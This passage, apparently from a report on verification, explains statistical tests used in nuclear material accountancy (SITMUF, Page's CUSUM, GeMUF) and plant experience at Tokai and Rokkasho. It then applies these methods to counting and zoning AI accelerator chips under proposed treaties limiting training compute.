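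Suppose two successive MUFs have variances of 4 and 5 kg², and a covariance of −2 kg² because both include the inventory taken between them. Each MUF shows an apparent loss of 3 kg. The first SITMUF is 3/√4 = 1.5.

The second calculation takes the first balance into account. An apparent loss in the first period suggests that staff measured the intermediate inventory too low, which should produce an apparent gain in the second. The predicted second MUF is (−2/4) × 3 = −1.5 kg, and the observed MUF of 3 kg is 4.5 kg above that. The remaining variance is 5 − (−2)²/4 = 4 kg², so the second SITMUF is 4.5/2 = 2.25. On its own, the second MUF would be only 3/√5 = 1.34 standard deviations above zero. Two apparent losses in a row are more suspicious than either one alone because an error in the shared inventory can't explain both.

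In general, let V be the covariance matrix of the earlier MUFs, c the list of their covariances with the new one, and v the variance of the new one. Then

SITMUF = (new MUF − cᵀV⁻¹ × earlier MUFs) / √(v − cᵀV⁻¹c)

According to Shoman, Pike and Woods developed this transformation, and it was difficult to calculate until Picard found a shortcut. Picard's method uses the Cholesky decomposition, which splits the covariance matrix of the whole series into a matrix C times its own transpose, where C has only zeros above the diagonal. In the example, the first row of C is (2, 0) and the second is (−1, 2). The SITMUF values x₁ and x₂ are the solution of

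2x₁ = 3
−x₁ + 2x₂ = 3

which again gives 1.5 and 2.25. Each equation involves only the current and earlier balances, so a new balance adds an equation without changing the values already calculated.

K. B. Stewart had reached the same result in 1958 while looking for a better estimate of the opening inventory. At the end of the first period, the accountant has both a book inventory and a measured one. In the example, each has an error variance of 2 kg², so their average has a variance of only 1 kg². Starting the second period from this average gives an apparent loss of 4.5 kg with a variance of 4 kg², as before. When the two variances differ, the more accurate inventory gets more weight. If the same calibration covers several periods, Stewart's method no longer removes the correlation, and accountants need the full covariance matrix.

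Predictions improve as the series grows. With the figures for the 1985 model plant, the standard deviation left after prediction falls from 4.0 kg for the first balance to about 2.5 kg after a few dozen, because the earlier balances can be used to estimate the constant systematic error. But stealing the same amount in every period affects the MUFs in the same way as a systematic error, so the transformation gradually subtracts the theft too.

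### Four tests on a series

In a period-by-period test, the inspector raises an alarm as soon as a single value exceeds a threshold. To keep the total false-alarm probability at α over n independent values, the inspector sets it at 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n) for each test. For 60 balances and a total of 5%, this is 0.085% per balance, so a SITMUF value must exceed 3.14 to raise an alarm. That threshold works for abrupt losses but is too high to suit slow ones.

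The cumulative MUF test adds up the original MUFs from the first balance onwards. The inspector raises an alarm after balance t if

MUF₁ + MUF₂ + … + MUFₜ > sₜ

The thresholds sₜ differ because the uncertainty of the total changes as balances accumulate.

Page's test, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial quality control, is the standard CUSUM test. Starting from S₀ = 0, the inspector calculates

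Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ > h. Here xₜ is usually the SITMUF value, k is the reference value and h is the decision threshold. Burr and Hamada describe Page's test on SITMUF as the most common sequential test in safeguards. It works on other series too, such as counts of failed chips.

Cumulative MUF differs from Page's CUSUM test, despite the similar names. If measurement errors have brought the cumulative MUF down to −10 kg, a thief can take 10 kg before the total returns to zero. Page's test resets its score to zero whenever it would go negative, so old apparent gains can't offset a new loss. It also subtracts k each time, so ordinary fluctuations don't build up. Unlike the Page score, however, cumulative MUF estimates how many kilograms are missing.

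The power-one test uses the running total of the SITMUF values. With a total false-alarm probability of α, the inspector raises an alarm when

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ > √((t + m) × (ln(t/m + 1) − 2 ln α))

The inspector chooses the positive number m to control when false alarms are most likely. With α at 5% and m at 10, the threshold is 11.6 after 10 balances and 23.6 after 60. The threshold rises slightly faster than the random drift of the total, so the false-alarm probability stays within 5% even if the test runs forever. If a loss keeps raising the average x by a fixed amount, the total is certain to cross the threshold eventually, so statisticians call this a test of power one.

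The following series shows how Page's test works with k = 0.5 and h = 2.5.

| Balance | x | Previous S + x − 0.5 | New S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.7, alarm |

No single value exceeds 1.645, the usual 5% threshold for one balance. The alarm comes from five moderately high values in a row.

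Shoman recommends setting k to half the loss that the test should detect, measured in standard deviations of the balance. A k of 0.5 therefore suits a loss of one standard deviation per balance. A smaller k is better for slower losses and a larger one for abrupt losses. An inspector can also run two versions of Page's test side by side, each with its own k and h.

Sandia's MAPIT toolkit offers Page's test with k set to 0.5, but the code printed in its user's guide has an apparent error. It adds the previous SITMUF value, rather than the previous score, to the new value, so it never combines more than two balances. On the series above, its highest score would be 1.8, and it would raise no alarm. Users should first try the tool on a short series like this one.

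### How to set the thresholds

Statisticians describe a sequential test with no end date by its average run length, the average number of balances until an alarm. If the values are independent and each is tested separately, the average run length is one divided by the probability of an alarm at each balance. A test with a 5% false alarm probability, applied to a balance every five working days, would give a false alarm about once every 20 balances, or 100 working days.

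Page's test has no such simple formula for the average run length, but Avenhaus and colleagues derive an integral equation for it that a computer can solve. A standard approximation gives about 70 balances between false alarms for k = 0.5 and h = 2.5. Page's test gives false alarms less than a third as often as a threshold of 1.645 on single values, yet in the example it gave an alarm where that threshold would not have.

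The next table compares it with a test of single values with the same false-alarm rate. The loss is how much the theft raises each SITMUF value.

| Loss per balance | Page's test (k = 0.5, h = 2.5) | Single values (threshold 2.18) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 70 balances | about 70 balances |
| 1 standard deviation | 5.4 balances | 8.4 balances |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.5 balances | 1.3 balances |

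Page's test detects the slow loss sooner and the large one slightly later. One false alarm in 70 balances may still be too many for a plant that closes a balance every week. The inspector would have to raise h to about 5.2 to limit the probability of a false alarm over 60 balances to about 5%. The test would then take about 11 balances on average, instead of five, to detect a loss of one standard deviation per balance.

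Analysts usually find h by simulation. A computer draws thousands of loss-free series of the planned length, runs Page's test on each and records the highest score. The analyst sets h so that only 5% of the series exceed it. To find the detection probability, the analyst then adds a loss to the simulated series and counts the alarms. Shoman points out that thresholds for SITMUF depend only on the length of the series, so the same h works for every plant. Each plant needs its own simulation for cumulative MUF, because those thresholds depend on the covariance matrix.

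### Which test detects which loss

Avenhaus and colleagues compared the tests on their model plant across 60 balances (300 working days), with a total false-alarm probability of 5% for each test. In the table, "transformed" means they first removed the correlations. The tests on transformed values were two-sided, so a run of unusually low values could also raise an alarm. The "best possible" column shows the detection probability for an inspector who knows the loss pattern in advance.

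| Loss | Best possible | Cumulative MUF | CUSUM on original MUFs | Single transformed values | CUSUM on transformed values | Power-one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kg over balances 1–40 | 97% | 8% | 8% | 13% | 76% | 32% |
| 30 kg over balances 21–60 | 97% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 89% | 71% |
| 30 kg over balances 20–25 and 45–50 | over 99% | 6% | 8% | 75% | 96% | 72% |
| 30 kg in every fifth balance from 11 to 46 | over 99% | 5% | 8% | 20% | 49% | 38% |
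| 500 kg spread evenly over all 60 | 95% | 90% | 94% | 22% | 26% | 50% |

The CUSUM test on transformed values is the best practical test for every loss that starts or stops during the series. Tests on the original MUFs detect these losses barely more often than they give false alarms, because the 30 kg loss is small compared with the 154 kg uncertainty of the total. The transformation removes most of that uncertainty by comparing each balance with the plant's earlier ones.

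This comparison requires balances without a theft. When the loss runs from balance 1 to 40 or from 21 to 60, the 20 balances without a theft are together at one end of the series, and the same CUSUM test has a detection probability of 76% or 89%. When the loss runs from balance 11 to 50, there are only ten such balances at each end, and the detection probability falls to 55%.

If the thief takes the same amount in every balance, there is no loss-free balance to compare with the others, and the ranking of the tests reverses. The tests on original MUFs detect the 500 kg loss at least 90% of the time, while the CUSUM test on transformed values detects it only 26% of the time. A constant loss is close to the worst case in Avenhaus and Jaech's theorem, for which the sum of all the MUFs is the best test. But 500 kg is more than 60 significant quantities. If the thief spread a loss of 50 kg evenly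 over the 60 balances, even the best possible test would detect it only 9% of the time.

The alarm can also come too late to stop the theft. When 50 kg was stolen over balances 1 to 40, the CUSUM test on transformed values detected the loss 99.8% of the time, but on average only at about balance 50. The transformation had probably treated the theft as a calibration error, so when the theft stopped, the MUFs fell below the predicted level and the two-sided test gave an alarm for the drop. The high detection rate therefore depends on the thief stopping. When the 50 kg was stolen in two bursts of six balances, the alarm came on average two to four balances after the first burst began.

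Among the tests on original MUFs, cumulative MUF is better at detecting early losses, as Shoman also notes. In the model plant, its σ is about 26 kg after ten balances but 154 kg after 60, so the same loss is easier to detect near the start.

Avenhaus and colleagues recommend running two tests, one on cumulative sums of the original MUFs and one on the transformed values, and limiting their combined false-alarm probability. They warn against running every available test at once. The recommended pair can still miss a thief who takes a small, constant amount in every period, starting with the first balance.

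*Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* similarly compares tests by their average time to detect protracted losses at an industrial-scale plant, but does not name a best one.

### PROSA and the search for a third test

The Karlsruhe research centre put several of these tests into a computer program called PROSA. *Present and Future Aspects of PROSA* (Beedgen, 1987) describes the first version, which ran on an IBM personal computer. The user enters a series of MUFs, the plant's measurement errors and a false-alarm probability. PROSA then finds the thresholds by simulation and applies a cumulative MUF test, Page's test and the power-one test. In Beedgen's examples, each test has a false-alarm probability of 5%, so the chance that at least one of the three gives a false alarm could be as high as 15%.

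In practice, the power-one test added little to Page's test, because both accumulate the same transformed values. The cumulative MUF test was also poor at detecting losses at the end of the series. At a model plant, it detected the removal of 30 kg of plutonium in the last of 23 balances only about 11% of the time. Beedgen proposed replacing the power-one test with a new test called GeMUF.

GeMUF adapts the Neyman–Pearson test, which requires a known loss pattern, by using the observed MUFs as estimates of the losses. The test statistic, MUFᵀV⁻¹MUF, equals the sum of the squared SITMUF values. Squaring gives a single large value much more weight than several moderate ones. In Beedgen's example with the 30 kg loss, GeMUF gave an alarm at the last balance while cumulative MUF did not. This was one simulated series, so it doesn't establish a detection rate.

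The same property makes GeMUF poor at detecting slow losses. The squares of the seven values in the Page example add up to 6.1. Without any loss, the sum would average 7, so GeMUF would not flag this series. It therefore complements Page's test but can't replace it.

### Joint CUSUMs and methods that learn from data

Later work combined tests for different kinds of loss more systematically. In *Revisiting Statistical Aspects of Nuclear Material Accounting*, Burr and Hamada (2013) compared an annual test of cumulative MUF with more frequent tests of single values and joint CUSUM tests, over periods of one and two years. They conclude that when balances are frequent, it is appropriate to evaluate a test by the decisions it produces as data arrive, not only at the end of a fixed period. A CUSUM score can also carry over from one year to the next, which makes it harder for a thief to avoid detection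 by splitting a theft between two annual tests.

Other researchers have tried to improve the detection of slow losses by learning the normal behaviour of the MUF series from past data. Burr and Hamada (2014) compared two ways of preparing the series for a joint CUSUM test. The first, the SITMUF transformation, uses an estimate of the covariance matrix. The second uses time-series models or smoothing to predict each MUF from the data, without that estimate. SITMUF gives better results if the errors are normally distributed and the covariance matrix is accurate.

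This is also a reason to be cautious about machine-learning detectors trained only on past MUFs. A monthly balance gives only 12 values a year, and a detector would have to learn from them what accountants already know from instrument calibration. If the normal model is correct, no detector can outperform the Neyman–Pearson test for a known loss pattern. Machine learning would be more promising where the errors aren't normal or where it can use other data. Burr and Hamada describe growing interest in data that operators already collect to control the process, such as readings from inside tanks. These data are far more frequent than balances, but inspectors need a training period to establish what is normal before they can set an alarm threshold.

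### When the error model is wrong

Every SITMUF value depends on the covariance matrix, which accountants have to estimate. Underestimating the measurement errors can cause false alarms. Beedgen simulated a plant with no missing material, whose input measurements had random and systematic errors of 1% each, then analysed the MUFs as if both errors were 0.3%. Both Page's test and the cumulative MUF test went far over their thresholds. With the correct 1%, neither test gave an alarm. Beedgen suggests that operators could use such alarms to find mistakes in their error models. However, an inspector can't tell from the alarm alone whether the model is wrong or material is missing.

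Smaller mistakes matter too. If all measurement errors are 30% larger than assumed, the average time between false alarms for Page's test with k = 0.5 and h = 2.5 falls from about 70 balances to about 25. If the errors are overstated by 30%, false alarms become rare, but a loss of one true standard deviation per balance takes nearly nine balances to detect instead of about five.

Thresholds based on small samples are often too low. Burr and colleagues studied thresholds for the difference between an operator's measurement and an inspector's, estimated from three earlier inspections of ten items each. When random and systematic errors were equally large, a threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations kept the false-alarm probability at or below 5% in only 38% of cases. Achieving this in 99% of cases required a threshold of 2.94, or 4.23 when systematic error was four times as large as random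 error. Thresholds for a series of MUFs also depend on estimated errors, and raising them to allow for uncertainty in those estimates reduces the chance of detecting a loss.

In the 2014 comparison, Burr and Hamada found that SITMUF was robust to modest errors in the covariance matrix on average across many simulated plants, though results at any particular plant could be worse. The average helps an agency choose a standard method, but an inspector at one plant still needs to know whether that plant's covariance matrix is accurate.

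Burr and Hamada propose improving the estimate with the plant's own balances. The analyst starts with the error figures from calibration records and updates them by Bayes' theorem, using balances from a training period. The estimates of systematic error are again the hardest to improve, since a full year of monthly balances under one calibration gives only one observation of each systematic error. The training period must also be free of losses, including theft, because the analyst would otherwise mistake some of the missing material for measurement error and set the thresholds too high.

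## How often to close a balance, and how many missing chips matter

Sequential tests need a new MUF every few days or weeks, but a plant can't stop and clean out its equipment that often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator closes balances while the process runs, measuring the material within reach and estimating the rest.

### Taking an inventory of a running plant

In a reprocessing plant, much of the plutonium is dissolved in tanks. Instruments measure the volume in a tank by blowing air through tubes that dip into the liquid. The pressure needed to push out bubbles depends on the liquid's depth and density. The difference in pressure between two tubes ending at different heights gives the density, which is then used to calculate the depth. A calibration of the tank converts depth into volume, and multiplying the volume by the plutonium concentration in a sample gives the mass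 of plutonium. In *Nuclear Material Monitoring for the Reprocessing Plant RT-1 at Mayak*, Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and colleagues put the error in the volume at less than 0.1% if the operator corrects for known biases.

Some of the plutonium is in pipes, pumps, separation columns and evaporators, where nobody can measure it directly. Operators estimate this "unmeasurable inventory" from flow rates and equipment design, or from measurements in connected tanks. The operator of Japan's Rokkasho plant built scale models of its columns and its plutonium evaporator to develop formulas for how much plutonium the real equipment contains.

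The solution also keeps moving during the inventory, so staff could count a batch in one tank and then again in the next. The operator therefore declares a single cutoff time for all the figures, chosen so that as much material as possible is in calibrated tanks. Inspectors use continuous level readings to track any solution that moves before they can verify it.

The estimates are the weak point. If plutonium slowly builds up in a pipe and the formula doesn't allow for it, the balances show a loss that never happened, while a formula that assumes too much build-up can hide a theft. A clean-out inventory corrects both mistakes, because staff flush the equipment and measure what comes out. Frequent balances therefore supplement the yearly inventory but don't replace it. At Mayak, a Russian plant where much of the equipment can't be emptied even for an inventory, Janssens-Maenhout and colleagues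 likewise added continuous monitoring to the periodic inventories that Russian rules require.

### Experience at Tokai and Rokkasho

Researchers began studying near-real-time accountancy at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant in 1978, the year it opened. The plant could process about 100 tonnes of fuel a year. The method didn't come into use there until 1991, with a balance closed every month. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), inspectors could then evaluate each monthly MUF sooner, but they found the software awkward, and its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up. A major problem was that the operator had no reliable figures for its own measurement errors.

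Rokkasho's design capacity is eight times Tokai's. The IAEA planned to verify Rokkasho's in-process inventory about every ten days, partly because the automatic sampling system can draw from only a few tanks at once. Inspectors could not collect enough random samples at a single monthly cutoff, but three smaller checks a month need fewer samples each.

The plant has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras, but Ehinger and Johnson write that its planners always knew the measurements would not be sensitive enough to detect the loss of a significant quantity statistically. The IAEA therefore added short-notice visits, random sampling at other points in the plant and checks of operating records to confirm that the plant was running as declared.

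Rokkasho has still not begun commercial production, so its ten-day balances have not yet been through a year of it. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) reported in May 2026 that the operator had postponed completion 27 times. The government was keeping to the latest deadline, the end of March 2027, but the local governor said the plant "will definitely be delayed" again. Under the operator's January 2026 plan, summarised in International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant would separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028, and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030.

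### What frequent balances gain and cost

An illustrative plant processes 3,200 kg of plutonium a year, the rate planned for Rokkasho in 2030. Errors in measuring the flow come to 1% of the plutonium processed in a balance period, and errors in estimating the inventory contribute 2 kg to the σ of every balance. Somebody takes 8 kg at once. The inspector divides a total false-alarm probability of 5% a year equally among the balances.

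| Balance closed | σ of one balance | False-alarm probability per test | Probability of detecting the 8 kg loss at the next closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 32.1 kg | 5% | 8% |
| Quarterly | 8.2 kg | 1.3% | 10% |
| Monthly | 3.3 kg | 0.43% | 41% |
| Every 10 days | 2.2 kg | 0.14% | 75% |
| Every 5 days | 2.0 kg | 0.07% | 76% |

Closing more often improves detection because less plutonium passes through the plant between closings, so the flow error is smaller. At ten days, most of the error comes from the inventory. Closing every five days would double the work and raise the chance of detection by one percentage point. If the operator instead halved the inventory error to 1 kg, ten-day balances would detect the loss more than 99% of the time.

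Closing balances more often doesn't help against a thief who steals slowly. If he spread the 8 kg evenly over the year, testing each balance separately would detect the loss less than 10% of the time at any of these intervals. Avenhaus and Jaech proved that, for this kind of loss, no test guarantees a better chance of detection than a test of the yearly sum.

An alarm on a ten-day balance also leaves the inspector only ten days of records to search, instead of a year's. It doesn't show where in the plant the material went. Janssens-Maenhout, Dechamp and Dzbikowicz make this point about La Hague, in France, in *Monitoring of Nuclear Material Movements at a Reprocessing Plant*. Each of the plant's two production lines handles about 800 kg of plutonium a month. The measurement error is below 1%, but 1% of 800 kg is already a significant quantity. Euratom's inspectors therefore also use software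 that follows the signals from individual steps. For example, the software flags an incomplete sequence if a fuel assembly goes to the measuring pit and back to the pool without entering the chopping machine.

Closing balances often takes staff. When Tokai was running, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts and sent more for the monthly inventory. More balances also mean more discrepancies to investigate. In 1985, Avenhaus and colleagues noted that safeguards had no generally accepted procedure for following up an alarm.

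### A goal quantity for chips

A chip account would need its own equivalent of the 8 kg significant quantity. The one derived here is inferred from published proposals to limit AI training. The most specific numbers are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 accelerators would have to be in a declared facility.

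The number of chips that a thief needs for a run is

chips = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds available)

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilization, which gives 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁴ operations therefore takes about 11,700 chip-days (a chip-day is one H100 working for one day). Sixteen H100s would need two years, which matches the draft's figure. The table gives the number of H100s, rounded up, for each threshold.

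| Threshold | Run of 30 days | Run of 90 days | Run of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (monitoring) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10²³ (ban on further training of existing models) | 39 | 13 | 4 |
| 10²⁴ (ban on new training) | 390 | 130 | 33 |

For a banned run of 90 days, the goal quantity is 130 chips, which would cost about $4 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues use. A thief who used 16-bit numbers, or ran the chips at 25% utilization, would need 260. An inspector should use the lower number, because a goal of 260 would be too high for detecting a thief who uses the chips efficiently.

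The 130 missing chips could come from several sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume as a precaution that developers will be able to train a large model across several data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, 13 chips missing from each of ten sites are as serious as 130 missing from one, and the account needs a total for all sites.

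Other researchers would set the goal much higher. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. If that means 3,000 H100s for 90 days, the total is 270,000 chip-days, enough for a training run 23 times the threshold of the draft's ban. They chose this scale partly to avoid intruding on small users. They also warn that small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation. The choice between 130 chips and 3,000 depends on how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous, which accountants can't decide.

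### A deadline for chips

The chip equivalent of the IAEA's conversion time is the time needed to install diverted chips and complete a forbidden run. If installation takes 30 days (an illustrative figure), a thief with 130 H100s needs 120 days in total, one with 390 needs 60 days, and one with 10,000 needs little more than 30 days.

A chip thief with more time needs fewer chips, whereas a plutonium thief needs about 8 kg however long he has. The goal quantity for chips therefore depends on how often the account closes. In the worst case, the thief takes the chips just after a count. Suppose the results of the next count arrive 15 days after it, which is the deadline EU rules set for nuclear operators' monthly reports. Suppose also that inspectors then need 30 days to find the chips and stop the run. The thief loses the same 30 days to installation, so he can train for the balance period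 plus the 15-day reporting lag. "Continuous" closing means that an automatic system reports a missing chip within a day.

The last two columns give the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the missing chips. These numbers come from applying the earlier sampling formula to a list of 100,000 H100s.

| Balance closed | Training time | H100s needed for 10²⁴ FLOP | Checks per count | Checks per year |
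|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | 1 day | 11,700 | – | – |
| Monthly | 45 days | 260 | 1,150 | 13,800 |
| Quarterly | 105 days | 112 | 2,640 | 10,600 |
| Yearly | 380 days | 31 | 9,210 | 9,210 |

Closing the balance quarterly instead of yearly forces a thief to take more than three times as many chips, but requires only about 15% more checks a year, because each count has to find a larger theft and so can be smaller. A thief who takes fewer chips has to keep them longer, so more counts happen while they are missing. For example, a thief with only 60 chips would need them for 195 days, and two quarterly counts with fresh random samples would have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them missing.

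The main drawbacks of frequent counts are extra visits and disputes. Counting twelve times a year instead of four triples the number of trips and the occasions for a false alarm. The calculation also assumes that inspectors can tell a diverted chip from one that has failed. For the 10²⁴ limit, quarterly counts look reasonable. They also fit the draft by Scher and colleagues, under which states would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice of any transfer.

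Faster reporting can replace some of the counts. With monthly closing, cutting the lag from 15 days to two would raise the number of chips the thief needs from 260 to about 365, without any extra counts. In a continuous account, software could list which chips respond over the network. This list would keep the account current between inventories, as tank readings do in a reprocessing plant. But an owner might be able to deceive the software, so physical counts would still be necessary.

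A larger stock requires more checks. Finding the same 112 missing chips in a national stock of one million would take about 26,400 checks per count. With Baker and colleagues' larger scale, taken as 270,000 chip-days, a thief facing quarterly counts would need about 2,600 chips, and fewer than 120 checks of the 100,000-chip list would be enough to detect the loss.

Closing the balance, however often, does not protect against the misuse of chips that stay where they are. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours at the same utilization. Scher and colleagues therefore combine the register with continuous monitoring of what the chips are doing.

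### A goal that shrinks every year

A chip goal would go out of date quickly, unlike the IAEA's significant quantities. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three each year. Chips also get faster. The table starts from the 130 H100s for a 90-day run and shows how many chips would give the same capability later, rounded up. The last column also assumes, for illustration, that new chips double in speed every two years.

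| Years later | H100s, with better algorithms | Newest chips, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 44 | 31 |
| 2 | 15 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 |

After two years of algorithmic progress, a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft would leave unmonitored, could do in 90 days what originally took 130 H100s. Algorithms can also improve in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven on its own. They therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the chips, and their draft lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately for 30 days in an emergency. If the research restrictions worked perfectly, only the hardware would improve, and the goal after two years would be 65 of the newest chips instead of eight.

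An account's goal should therefore be set in units of computing power, such as H100-equivalents, and revised at least once a year. Even then, counting becomes impractical if algorithms keep improving at the estimated rate. After three years, a quarterly count of 100,000 H100s would have to detect the loss of five, so inspectors would need to check about 45,000 chips each time for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five missing.

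## Dividing the chip supply chain into accounting zones

To find that a chip is missing, an inspector needs to know where it should be and who was responsible for it there. Nuclear accountants establish this by dividing plants into balance areas. Their rules for drawing these areas can also guide how to divide the chip supply chain, although chips change form several times between silicon wafer and server.

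### Drawing boundaries in a fuel plant

Planners draw the boundaries of a balance area to fit its key measurement points, because staff have to measure every transfer and inventory. These points include flow points, where material crosses the boundary, and inventory points, where it rests in a measurable form. The IAEA handbook also advises planners to consider where inspectors could use seals and cameras. Most facilities need only one area, but large manufacturing and reprocessing plants often need several because a single balance gives too little control over what happens inside.

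A hypothetical plant makes uranium fuel for power reactors. Uranium oxide powder arrives in sealed, numbered drums. Staff press the powder into pellets, bake and grind them, load them into metal tubes and weld the tubes shut to make fuel rods. They then bundle the rods into assemblies. Three balance areas would suit this plant.

| Area | Type | Inventory points | Flow points at the exits |
|---|---|---|---|
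| Drum store | Item | Drum racks | Scale where staff weigh each drum before opening it |
| Process | Bulk | Powder hoppers, pellet trays, scrap store | Station where staff weigh the pellets for each rod; waste exit |
| Rods and assemblies | Item | Rod racks, assembly store | Shipping dock |

Both internal boundaries lie where the operator already weighs the uranium. A boundary between the press and the furnace would be worse, because unbaked pellets may still contain binder. The plant would need an extra measurement, and the error in that measurement would affect the balances on both sides. The chosen boundaries also keep loose material out of the item areas, where MUF should be zero. If staff cut open a rod that failed inspection, its pellets return to the process area and the operator records the transfer.

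Operators report movements across an area's boundary to the IAEA through their state authority, but not movements within the area. They must also report some changes that involve no movement, such as a change in the category of uranium or the splitting of a batch.

The account must cover uranium ore concentrate in a conversion plant, but it need not start at the mine. It ends only when the IAEA agrees that nobody could in practice use or recover the material, or when another state takes responsibility for it.

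### Seven zones for accelerators

The following division applies these rules to accelerators. It is inferred from nuclear practice, and no agency uses it. A die is the piece of silicon that holds one processor, and a package is the sealed component that joins one or more dies to memory.

| Zone | Unit counted | Flow points | Inventory points | Record holder | What leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
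| Wafer fabrication | Wafer, then die position | Blank-wafer intake; dispatch after testing | Process line; wafer store | Foundry | Tested wafers; scrap |
| Packaging with memory | Die, then package | Wafer and memory intake; final test | Die store; packaging line; finished packages | Packaging firm | Working packages; rejects |
| Board and server assembly | Package, then board, then server | Package intake; shipping dock | Component store; assembly line; finished servers | Board and server makers | Servers; loose boards; rejects |
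| Distribution | Board or server, with a list of the chips inside | Warehouse gate | Warehouse | Distributor or reseller | Boards and servers for buyers |
| Data centre | Installed or spare accelerator | Loading dock | Racks; spares store | Owner or operator | Faulty, resold and retired accelerators |
| Repair | Accelerator | Returns desk; dispatch | Workshop; replacement stock | Manufacturer or repair firm | Repaired and replacement accelerators; scrap |
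| Disposal | Accelerator, until destruction | Intake; shredder | Locked store | Recycler | Destroyed accelerators, which leave the account |

Each boundary lies where the chips change hands or form. If one company both makes and packages wafers, a boundary between the two stages is still useful because the unit being counted changes. Swapping a faulty accelerator for a spare in the same building isn't a transfer, but sending the faulty one to the manufacturer is.

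A chip in a truck also needs a record holder. The simplest rule is that the sender stays responsible until the receiver confirms delivery.

Thousands of universities and small firms own a few accelerators each, and a separate balance for every owner would be wasteful. The IAEA allows a state to combine several laboratories that use small amounts of nuclear material in one balance area. A national authority could likewise combine small chip owners in one zone.

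### Where the unit changes and an identity begins

Suppose a foundry makes 1,000 wafers with 60 die positions each, and 45,000 of the 60,000 dies pass the test. The packaging firm joins the good dies in pairs, as in Nvidia's B200, and starts 22,500 packages. Of these, 900 fail, and the remaining 21,600 go onto boards and then into 2,700 servers with eight accelerators each. All these numbers except the two dies per package are illustrative.

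The accountant can follow the silicon through every change by counting in dies:

60,000 = 15,000 failed dies + 1,800 dies in failed packages + 43,200 dies in finished accelerators

Nothing here requires weighing, so the equation should balance exactly. But it can balance even when some of its entries are false. If 600 of the dies recorded as failed actually work and an employee takes them, they are enough for 300 accelerators, at two dies each, that will never appear in any later list. An H100 has only one processor die, so at 45 good dies per wafer, three wafers would hold enough silicon for 130 H100s. That many H100s are enough for a 90-day training run at the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

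Memory purchases provide a separate check. If each package takes eight stacks of memory, 22,500 packages need 180,000 stacks. A packaging firm that bought 190,000 would have to show the other 10,000 in storage or among its rejects. The packaging firm doesn't control the memory supplier's records, which makes this check harder to defeat.

The account also needs an identity that stays with the processor. Manufacturers commonly mark each wafer with a code, and a test map records the result for every position on it. The wafer code and position together identify a die in the records, but once the wafer is cut, nobody can read them from the die unless the manufacturer has stored them there. Many processors contain tiny fuses that the manufacturer burns during testing to store a permanent number. Depending on the product, this can happen while the wafer is whole or only after packaging. A serial-number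 account can't start until that number is stored. Before that, the accountant has to rely on counts and on physical control of the rejects.

Serial numbers on boards and servers are assigned later than the number inside the processor, and they identify a chip less reliably because a repairer can replace a board in a server or relabel a board. The account should therefore use the number inside the processor as its main key and list the board and server as details that may change. If a server left the factory with eight accelerators and reached its buyer with seven, the account would then show one missing chip instead of one complete server.

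### What the published proposals specify

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) contains the most detailed public plan for a chip account. Under its hypothetical treaty, states would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip, and would declare the machines that make the chips. The treaty would allow chips suited to data centres only in production, storage, data-centre or elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker presents the plan as evidence that verification is feasible, not as a policy recommendation.

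Baker's measures fit the zones well, although he doesn't divide the chain into balance areas. At the foundry, where serial numbers may not yet exist, inspectors would put instruments on the machines or their power supply to check production levels. They would also look for undeclared purchases of materials and monitor the exits continuously. At data centres and warehouses, they would ask to see a random sample of the listed chips, an idea he takes from the researcher Yonadav Shavit.

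A warehouse operator can defeat such a sample by claiming to have shipped the requested chips yesterday. Baker proposes a minimum holding period between receiving chips and shipping them. If a reseller had to hold each delivery for, say, two weeks, inspectors could check the chips before they moved on, but the chips would sit idle for two weeks at every stop where the rule applies. For disposal, he suggests that inspectors confirm the chips' destruction, or that owners store old chips until they are unusable or obsolete.

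The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further in one respect. It would have states gather existing chips into monitored facilities, which would leave fewer sites and so fewer boundaries to watch. It relies on the small number of chip suppliers to make new production traceable.

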